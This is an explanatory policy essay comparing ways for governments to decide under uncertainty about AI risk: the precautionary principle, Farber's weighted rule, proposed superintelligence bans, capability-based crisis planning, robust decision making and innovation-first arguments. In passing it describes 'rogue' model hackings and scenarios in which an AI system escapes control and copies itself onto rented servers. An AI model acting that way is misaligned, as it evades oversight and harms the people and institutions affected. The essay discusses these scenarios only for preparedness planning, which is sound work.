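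Loss of control over AI probably passes that test today. Researchers have found that AI systems are improving at the relevant skills, and members of Congress can now point to real hackings that involved "rogue" models. But those hackings were far less harmful than extinction would be, and past fears about other technologies give some reason for doubt. Gardiner's other main example was genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power, but Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

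Some philosophers doubt that any single set of conditions can determine when precaution is justified. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about caution better than his principle does, and that forms of precaution can't be ranked on a scale from weak to strong. If so, a regulator should not treat Sunstein's versions as degrees of one principle, and may have to choose a different practice for each danger.

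### Farber's weighted rule

Maximin considers only the worst case. Farber would have officials consider the best case as well. They would give the worst case a weight, alpha (α), between 0 and 1, and the best case a weight of 1 − α. A pessimist chooses a high alpha, and at α = 1 the rule becomes maximin.

In Farber's example, officials have two models of a decision's consequences. The expected harm is 1 billion dollars under one model and 10 billion under the other, and nobody knows which is right. If α is the weight given to the 10 billion dollar model, the weighted harm in billions is 10α + 1(1 − α), or 1 + 9α. Suppose a measure costing 5 billion dollars would remove the harm completely. It is worth taking if 1 + 9α is more than 5, so α must be above 4/9, or about 0.44. An official who gives both models equal weight should therefore pay for it.

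A large possible benefit can change the answer. Suppose that in the better case the technology would also bring gains of 20 billion dollars, for a net gain of 19 billion. A ban would remove those gains along with the harm, whereas with a safeguard people would keep the gains and pay the 5 billion.

| Measure costing $5 billion | Weighted loss without it ($ billion) | Weighted loss with it ($ billion) | Worth taking if alpha is above |
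|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the harm, no benefit at stake | 10α + 1(1 − α) | 5 | 0.44 |
| Ban that also gives up the benefit | 10α − 19(1 − α) | 5 | 0.83 |
| Safeguard that keeps the benefit | 10α − 19(1 − α) | 5α − 15(1 − α) | 0.44 |

Only a strong pessimist would choose the ban, but the case for the safeguard remains just as good. Farber reached a similar view of nanotechnology, which might bring cancer treatments and clean water but also damage people's lungs. He opposed halting research because he thought the potential benefits were too great, but he favoured sustained safety studies and, until more was known about the risks, limits on uses that might expose the public.

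The rule is much stricter about climate change, where Farber sees less to gain from doing nothing. His worst case is the collapse of the world economy, at a cost of $1,000 trillion, and for the best case he generously assumes that warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion. Even an extreme optimist with an alpha of 0.01 gets a weighted loss of about $9 trillion (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1).

Advanced AI is a harder case because the potential losses and gains may both be enormous. If the worst case is a loss of 1,000 trillion dollars and the best case is a gain of the same size, the decision changes at an alpha of 0.5, so it depends entirely on whether whoever sets alpha is more cautious or more optimistic.

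Farber thinks it is an advantage that the rule brings this choice into the open. Officials would have to answer three questions:

1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to be worth considering?
2. What is the worst outcome worth considering?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing the two?

Politicians and voters can understand these questions, and journalists can ask why a minister answered as he did. Farber's alpha expresses caution, and an official can be cautious without believing that the worse model is likely. A sceptic might still call alpha a probability under another name, because in the example with two models, an alpha of 0.44 leads to the same decision as a 44% chance that the worse model is right. Farber gives no method for finding the correct alpha, but he suggests that the White House could set a standard value, so that one agency would not be far more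 pessimistic than another without a reason.

### Proposals to stop superintelligence

The most far-reaching precautionary proposal in AI policy is for governments to ban anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the argument bluntly in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it.

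The campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligent AI now, though they do not claim to know when disaster would come. The campaign group ControlAI says in *Superintelligent AI* that top experts consider the risk of extinction "on par with nuclear war", and that a prohibition can prevent it. Its founder, Miotti (2026), writes in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that "[i]nstead of waiting for another warning shot, governments need to act now". People have long complained that early warnings are ignored, but this danger might leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

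Legislators took up the idea in September 2026. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence, citing the "rogue" hackings as a reason (Slashdot, *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings*, 2026). Sanders also objects on political grounds to leaving humanity's future in the hands of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill with the same aim.

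At the United Nations that month, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to defend than a conditional one. It permanently gives up any gains superintelligence might offer, so defending it requires fully meeting Gardiner's second condition, that people care little about those gains. A conditional ban postpones the gains and puts the burden of proof on developers, but someone has to decide what counts as proof, which is its weakness.

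Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, offer one way to make that decision. Under their method, officials who approve a system must have a documented argument that it is safe and must show that they understand the argument. They must explain it, predict what would follow if part of it failed, and list what they do not understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through two cases on paper: a fictional robot company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The method could handle both, though no real decision-maker has yet taken the tests. The paper adds that it may be useful to learn that people cannot understand a highly advanced AI. Under a conditional ban, that would be a reason to keep the ban.

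Legislators also have to define what they are banning. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If he is right, the bill would take away benefits people have now, which makes the second condition much harder to meet. A narrower definition would answer his objection, but it might let a developer come very close to superintelligence without breaking the law.

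### Good drugs and tiny risks

Phillips-Robins objects that precaution would forbid good medicines. He imagines a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major long-term safety problem, in which case the drug would harm millions of people. A regulator following maximin would consider only those millions and reject the drug. Yet if the problem would harm 5 million people, the expected number of people harmed is just 50.

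Gardiner's version would allow the drug, because experts can estimate the odds and patients have a great deal to gain. Sunstein makes a similar point in reply to economists who say that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. That criticism is fair when the odds are known to be tiny, but he intends the rule for cases where nobody knows them.

Phillips-Robins does not think officials face cases where probabilities can't be assigned, because every choice, including doing nothing, implies a judgment about the odds. He argues that even a threshold of plausibility is an implicit probability. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

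The case for precaution may not depend on deep uncertainty. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is dislike of unknown odds. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra attention even when the odds are known, which the article defends as the better foundation. Someone who accepts the second reason might pay $20 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is only $10. They would still accept the heart drug if its benefits were large enough, because they give the worst case extra weight but still consider the other outcomes.

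### Danger on both sides

Many precautions carry catastrophic risks of their own. Phillips-Robins points out that research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it, and that AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. A rule against catastrophic risk therefore seems to forbid both building AI and refusing to build it.

Defenders of maximin can answer that it compares the two worst cases and does not treat them as equal. If a government delays superintelligence, people may die of diseases the technology would have cured, but their descendants can still have the cures, whereas extinction is permanent. This argument works only if humanity survives the delay and every country stops. If one country stops while another continues, the first gives up the benefits and still faces the danger. The argument therefore supports an international ban better than a national one,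 and even then its strength depends on how much harm a delay would do.

### Which precaution?

A government that fears a pandemic can stockpile masks, restrict laboratories or pay for vaccines. None of these makes the worst case impossible, so maximin gives no reason to choose one over another. Phillips-Robins complains that the principle offers little more guidance than "Do something!" Sunstein adds that money is limited. A country might face up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser disasters, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends all its money on eliminating one of the catastrophes, it will have nothing left for disasters that are almost certain.

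Farber's rule is a partial reply, because officials can use it to compare measures that have a price. They would calculate the weighted loss under each measure, add the measure's cost, and choose the one with the lowest total. But they would still have to estimate how much each measure improves the worst case, and for AI these estimates are often guesses. Precaution is more useful for ruling out an option, such as releasing an untested model, than for dividing a budget among twenty safety programmes.

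### Precaution in a privacy decision

The same reasoning applies to privacy when a harm is irreversible. Suppose a health ministry wants to copy the medical records and fingerprints of 20 million people into one database. If a thief copies the database, the ministry can fix the security flaw but cannot get the data back, and patients cannot get new fingerprints. Alternatively, each hospital could keep its own records and share a patient's when a doctor requests them for treatment. The figures below are invented, and the right-hand column includes the harm to patients.

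| | If nobody steals the data | If a thief succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One central database | gains $500 million | loses $2.5 billion |
| Separate hospital files | gains $400 million | gains $300 million |

Separate files come out ahead even after a theft because the thief gets only one hospital's records, so maximin favours them. Under Farber's rule, an official should build the central database only if he gives the worst case a weight below about 0.03. Gardiner's conditions also fit well, because the central database offers only 100 million dollars more in the best case and thefts of medical data are realistic.

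Waiting is also easier to defend here than in many AI decisions. Sunstein notes that deep uncertainty sometimes turns into ordinary risk as people learn more. A ministry can keep its files separate now and merge them in five years if security improves, but it cannot undo a theft from a central database.

But precaution can sometimes favour the central database. If pooling the records would let researchers make discoveries worth 5 billion dollars, the central database would be 2.5 billion ahead even after a theft, and building it would be the right choice even under maximin. The ministry would then do better to look for a safeguard that keeps the benefit, such as leaving the fingerprints out.

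## The case for preparing for many possible futures

Some planners think governments spend too long arguing about which AI disaster is most likely. They want officials to ask what the government would need to be able to do if a disaster happened, instead of ranking disasters by likelihood. An AI system copying itself onto rented servers would be very different from an AI-assisted attack on hospital computers, but in both cases somebody would have to notice, decide which agency was in charge, and make a company shut something down. These are response capabilities, meaning things a government can do in a crisis.

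A capability that helps in many disasters is usually a better investment than one that helps in only one, and officials can often see this without knowing which disaster is coming. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, add that even the most probable scenario may never happen, or may unfold differently than planners imagined. Their view therefore differs from the strictest forms of precaution, in which officials build policy around one worst case.

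### Britain's influenza plan and Covid-19

The main historical evidence comes from Britain. Officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's gravest civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024). In 2018 they told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people.

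Besides influenza, officials planned for only one kind of outbreak, a new infectious disease modelled on SARS. In the 2019 version of their plans, they expected it to kill about 200 people and make about 2,000 ill. Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios, because it was a coronavirus like SARS but spread on the scale of influenza. Officials had expected to contain a small outbreak by tracing contacts, and had assumed that nothing could stop influenza from spreading. As a result, nobody had prepared to trace contacts nationwide.

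The health department had published its influenza strategy in 2011 and never updated it. Officials meant it to be flexible enough for other diseases, and it was described as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 struck. To find out whether the plan was flexible enough, officials would have had to test it against a disease that behaved differently, such as one that people without symptoms could pass on.

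The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that officials should plan for a range of scenarios and give less weight to likelihood. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, told the hearings his department had been "overreliant on plans, period". He said it now thinks more about flexible capabilities it can combine to suit the disease. The UK Government has accepted that the country was less prepared than it should have been.

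The case is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. After SARS and a similar disease, MERS, a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, so a better-informed ranking of risks might have included it. Hancock also thought that focusing on influenza was a smaller mistake than planning to cope with mass deaths instead of preventing them. The 2011 strategy prepared the country for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. If officials had added more diseases to the list but still assumed that none could be stopped, the country might have done little better.

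### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making is a method of testing policies against many possible futures and choosing one that does acceptably in most of them. Its aim, as Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, explains, is to improve decisions without first improving predictions. Usually analysts agree on a forecast and then look for the best policy to fit it. If people dispute the forecast, they may never get as far as the policy. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, start from the policy and work backwards:

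1. Officials and the people affected agree on their goals, list the policies open to them, and list what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They look for what the failures have in common.
4. Officials revise the policy to deal with those failures, decide whether the improvement is worth the cost, and run the new version. They repeat this until they have a policy they can accept.

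One of the first users was the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan was to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but the plan did not account for climate change. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the price of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. They counted the plan as failing in about 120 of these, because the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

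Costs rose that much only when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The managers then asked which measures they needed immediately and which could wait. Simply checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acting if the gap passed a set limit, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose to do this, expand recycling, and store surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures. Adopting every measure on the list would have removed nearly all of them, but would have been harder to carry out. Even customers who doubted climate change could support the revised plan, because they did not have to agree with the forecast.

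The method has also exposed a hidden assumption in official forecasts. In 2007, Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it eventually did. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office both predicted that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money if Congress paid those owners almost any compensation.

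Lempert and colleagues accept that the ordinary approach works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Their method also needs a way to work out what each policy would do in each future. The water agency had a computer model of its supplies. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system that had escaped control would react to a government's countermeasures, so officials have to rely much more on judgment when planning for AI.

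### Three policies in three futures

An example shows how this kind of planning can conflict with cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a government can make no preparation, prepare only for cyberattacks, or build general capabilities such as a crisis team and the means to shut down an AI service. It considers three futures: slow progress with no disaster, a cyber crisis, and a loss of control. The losses in the table are invented, are in billions of dollars, and include the cost of preparing.

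| Policy | Slow progress | Cyber crisis | Loss of control | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 250 | 4.5 |
| Cyber-only preparation | 10 | 20 | 400 | 400 | 250 | 12.2 |
| General preparation | 15 | 40 | 150 | 150 | 20 | 16.3 |

Regret is the difference between what a policy loses in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have lost. In a cyber crisis, cyber-only preparation is best, with a loss of 20. With no preparation the loss is 100, so the regret is 80. With general preparation the loss is 40, so the regret is 20. In a loss of control, general preparation is best, and each of the other two policies has a regret of 250. An official who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible will choose general preparation, as will one who follows maximin.

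The last column uses probabilities of 97% for slow progress, 2.5% for a cyber crisis and 0.5% for a loss of control. With no preparation, the expected loss is $4.5 billion (0.97 × 0 + 0.025 × 100 + 0.005 × 400). Under this rule, the government should do nothing, and general preparation is the worst of the three choices.

The rules give different answers because only expected loss takes account of the probabilities. General preparation costs 15 billion dollars in the future with a 97% chance, which adds 14.55 billion to its expected loss. It saves 250 billion in a loss of control, but the chance of that is 0.5%, so the expected saving is only 1.25 billion. An official who minimises regret gives both futures equal weight.

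The choice therefore depends on how far officials trust the 97%. They can test this by working out which probabilities would change their decision. If the chance of a cyber crisis stays at 2.5%, general preparation has the lowest expected loss once the chance of losing control passes about 5%. Officials with good evidence that the chance of losing control is below 1% should save the money, but those who cannot tell whether it is 0.5% or 10% have a reason to spend it on general preparation.

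The best choice also depends on how well the preparation would work. If general preparation reduced the loss in the third future only from 400 to 390, cyber-only preparation would have the smallest maximum regret, at 10. General preparation would still be the best choice under maximin, although the saving would hardly justify it. Officials may therefore learn as much from testing their crisis team as from commissioning another forecast.

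### Britain's National Capabilities Assessment

Britain has begun such tests, though not specifically for AI. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials assessed risks without properly asking what the country could do about them. In the National Capabilities Assessment of 2026, officials examined all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, they also set up a dedicated team to challenge the assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

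Officials still judged each capability against a reasonable worst case, the kind of scenario they had relied on too heavily before Covid-19. They are reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and will make changes from 2027. The assessment is internal, and although the Cabinet Office reports that the government is dealing with the assessment's "systemic findings", the public cannot tell from this which of the 23 capabilities are weak.

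A parallel review of local emergency planning covers cyberattacks and failures of telecoms, power and water, all of which an AI-assisted attack might cause. Mengesha and colleagues consider the national assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, because the country's official risk register treats AI as a slow-moving problem. They argue that the assessment lacks a set of AI scenarios.

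### A pilot for AI crises

In August 2026 they published a pilot of how officials might fill that gap. The five-person team chose four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. To avoid just listing the disasters they found most vivid, they wrote three yes-or-no questions for each class and looked for a scenario to match every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. For loss of control, one question was whether AI had started to improve itself.

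Three such questions give eight combinations in each class, or 32 in all. The team produced slightly fewer scenarios, 28 by one count in the paper and 29 by another. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose a more severe one.

They defined a capability as an action applied to a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, together mean cutting off an AI system that people are already using. For each scenario, a rater first answered three questions, which the team calls gates:

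- **Applicable:** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it?

The rater then scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects, each on a three-point scale. The team kept these answers separate instead of combining them into a single score, so that governments with different priorities could apply different decision rules to the same ratings.

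| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

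"No-regret" here means only that the capability would be useful and fairly safe to use. The term is unrelated to the regret in the loss table.

The team had identified 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in just 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment led with 32%. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely ends one, whereas containing deployment is useful less often but can be decisive.

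Governments would find it much harder to improvise in some crises than in others. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could do without preparation was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them.

If most rules produce a similar ranking, a government could start work before deciding how cautious it wants to be. But the evidence for this is slight. Mengesha and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves, gave each capability at most two, and describe the ranking as tentative. No government has handled most of these crises, so even an expert panel would be making informed guesses.

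The pilot also included only crisis scenarios, and its raters judged the harm from using a capability, not the cost of maintaining it for decades in case of need. These omissions are like deleting the slow-progress column from the loss table, after which making no preparation could never be the best choice. The ratings may help a government decide what to build first, but it would need other evidence to decide how much to spend.

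### Plans with triggers for review

A government that prepares for many futures still has to notice which one is happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) offers RAND's advice on this. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It recommends that governments ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of asking when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Defence planners already work this way when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is.

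Some policies are useful however quickly AI advances, while others depend on the timetable. A government will benefit from expert staff, the ability to evaluate AI systems and regular talks with other countries whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if progress is fast, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is slow. For policies that depend on timing, officials should state their assumption and decide in advance what would make them reconsider it. They might do so if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI systems have largely automated more than half of AI research.

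The right trigger depends on the policy. Security officials should respond when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Officials helping displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but they need to set up insurance and training schemes beforehand.

Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that automatically set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what such results mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The water agency could set a firm limit because a gap between supply and demand is fairly easy to measure.

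If a trigger leads only to a review, a busy minister can read the review and do nothing. There may also be little time to prepare. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many preparations would not be ready by then. They recommend starting at once with whatever officials can do quickly.

### Who chooses the scenarios?

Critics can object that planners who refuse to estimate probabilities still assign them implicitly when they choose scenarios. The United States once derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Counting the scenarios equally would have had the same effect as giving terrorism a weight of 80%. A capability useful only against terrorism would have helped in 12 scenarios, while one useful in every other kind of emergency would have helped in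 only three. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and continued to influence the list long after the threats had changed.

Mengesha and colleagues use fixed questions to make this kind of bias visible, and they accept that another team would have chosen different questions. Their list of scenarios leans towards rapid progress. When they compared it with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030, every scenario fitted at least two of the worlds, but only 14% fitted the one with the slowest progress. None of the four classes is specifically about privacy, so a capability for helping people whose medical records have leaked could rank low only because few scenarios call for it.

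Officials could reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by asking people with different worries to add scenarios and by checking whether the ranking changes when they remove a class of scenarios. Phillips-Robins's point that every choice implies a judgment about the odds applies here too, but a government that publishes its scenarios at least lets others see and dispute that judgment.

### Staff and legal powers

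A list of useful capabilities does not help much if nobody can build them. Before Covid-19, the head of Britain's emergency planning secretariat thought using several pandemic scenarios would take too many resources, and that her staff "did not realistically have the capacity". Planning for many futures takes more work than planning for one, and planning for AI requires specialists whom governments find hard to recruit.

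Britain has strengthened its general crisis skills by training more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023, including over 155 of the most senior. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also set up a team to study how AI could harm society. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team's first priorities include fraud, financial instability and overreliance on AI in systems such as energy grids. Its job is to monitor these risks, advise the government and test possible remedies, so other bodies would have to respond to an emergency.

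Those bodies may be vulnerable themselves, and a department that loses its computers in a cyberattack will struggle to help anyone else. In the UK's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, ministers acknowledge that the cyber risk to government is "critically high". Government Transformation's *Government Cyber Resilience report* (2025), an article on findings by the National Audit Office, describes a 2024 assessment of 58 vital government IT systems. Many had weaknesses in basic controls, including incident response plans.

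It is also unclear who would be in charge. Britain assigns each risk to a lead department. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing this arrangement for emergencies that affect the whole country, but the government has kept it. The UK Government (2025) says it now has internal plans that divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department for each catastrophic risk. However, a UK Parliament committee found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments are responsible for which parts of national security. Responsibility for an AI system that spread through banks, hospitals and power companies could fall to several departments or to none.

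Emergency legislation already lets British ministers make temporary regulations in the most serious crises, and a review of it is due to report in March 2027. The reviewers could test the legislation against the case of an AI system that copies itself onto rented servers, asking who has the authority to inspect the cloud company's machines and order the company to turn them off. If the machines are in another country, a British order may achieve little without that government's help.

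The United States has a similar problem. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), an October opinion article in Federal News Network, argues that the federal government must start rebuilding its expertise now. States have been adding duties for developers. California's reporting law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws depend on an office that can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. An official who receives a report within 24 hours still needs the power to act on it and colleagues who understand it.

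These shortages partly support general preparation, because a small staff can't maintain a separate plan for every disaster. But they also make the hardest crises seem even harder to handle. If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90% chance of working, there is only about a 28% chance that all of them work (0.9^12). A government that could afford only six of the 12 might be better off spending the money on preparing for a cyber crisis, where it can do more with what it already has.

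Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments start by naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. In the 2008 financial crisis and again during Covid-19, governments built such networks only after the emergency had begun. Both steps would cost little, but the lead institution would still need staff and legal authority, which only ministers and legislators can provide.

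## The case for innovation first

Cost-benefit analysis, precaution and general preparation can all lead governments to spend money or impose limits before anything has gone wrong. People who put innovation first worry that officials will give up useful technology to avoid dangers that never arrive. Some of them defend a general rule that people should be free to build new things without asking permission. Others focus on AI, which they expect to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope, so they want governments to strengthen those institutions and avoid restricting who may have the technology.

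### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the best-known advocate of the general rule, which he calls permissionless innovation. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls a "mother, may I" approach to policy. *The high price of regulating AI*, also from the institute, says that under his rule experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

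One of the main arguments for such a rule is about who notices a regulator's mistakes. Suppose an AI tool for reading chest scans would save 500 patients a year by catching cancers early but kill 20 by missing things a doctor would have seen, for a net gain of 480 lives a year. The regulator asks for two more years of tests, and the results help the company halve the deaths the tool causes. The delay results in a net loss of 960 lives (2 × 480), and because the improvement saves 10 lives a year, it would take 96 years to make up for the delay.

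If the regulator had approved the tool at once, 20 families a year would have had someone to blame. The relatives of the 960 will probably never learn that the tool could have saved those patients. A cautious official will therefore ask for more tests even when patients would be better off without the extra tests.

Livermore made nearly the opposite complaint, that agencies rarely have to justify doing nothing. Both can be right, because the effect of doing nothing depends on the law. A regulator that does nothing keeps a product off the market if the product needs approval, and lets it through otherwise. The argument from invisible victims is therefore much stronger against licences for AI models than against, say, a duty to report accidents. Prevention also has invisible beneficiaries, since nobody can name the people saved by a safeguard that stops an engineered epidemic.

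### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration adopted much of this outlook in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the White House's summary, *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan has more than 90 federal actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan's goals are not binding, but the administration directed agencies to remove regulations that may slow AI, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*.

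In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer asked Congress for a clear national framework for AI and urged it to stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. He worried that the growing number of state laws might leave a small company with dozens of sets of rules to follow.

Ford (2025) explains in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the administration's main reason for the plan was rivalry with China. Thierer's argument is different, because the value of freedom to experiment doesn't depend on whether China is ahead. A government that wants to beat China may decide to control the companies developing AI, and in 2026 the same administration began to involve itself in the release of leading models.

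Rivalry can also be a reason to prepare for disasters. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive national AI strategy.

### How AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out their theory in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They mean that people can and should remain in control of it, and that it will change society over decades. They divide the process into four stages:

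1. **Invention:** researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation:** companies turn the method into products.
3. **Adoption:** people and firms decide to use the products and learn how.
4. **Diffusion:** use spreads through society as organisations, laws and habits change.

Each stage has its own delays, and a breakthrough in the first stage does little to speed up the others. After Edison opened his first central power station, it took nearly 40 years for electricity to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

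Progress is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. The case also weakens the argument from invisible victims, because delaying the scan reader by two years causes no deaths if it doesn't work.

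Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Governments can therefore worry less about the speed of research and concentrate on how hospitals, banks and ministries use the results.

### Defences outside the model

Slow diffusion doesn't protect people from criminals, because they can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their view of deliberate attacks depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares.

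Advocates of putting innovation first doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might ask a model for a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for much the same email, and the model has no way to distinguish the two requests. The better defences are email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, which also work against emails that people write. For biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

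Defenders can also benefit from powerful tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided experts for years, and anyone can download them. Software makers gained more from these programs than attackers did because they had better access to their own systems. But for a period in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

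Supporters of putting innovation first have a similar answer to loss of control. They argue that organisations should give a system important powers only after it has performed well with less important ones, and should limit its access to what the task requires. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be taken out of use long before anyone let it run a factory.

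The resulting policies involve more government action than permissionless innovation. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection, developer transparency, early warning systems and more technical experts in government. They think governments should consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and they call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. But they object to broad categories, such as labelling all software for benefit claims "high-risk", which puts a program that reads scanned forms in the same class as one that refuses payments.

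Some advocates of putting innovation first oppose nonproliferation, policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring licences to build models or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Governments can guard the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. These advocates estimate that the models available to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones. They argue that restrictions would also leave a few companies in charge, and that a flaw in one popular model could expose everyone who relied on it.

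Supporters of putting innovation first cite encryption as a historical warning. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. It later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. In this case, a measure that officials had justified on security grounds would have damaged both privacy and security.

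### Liability after harm

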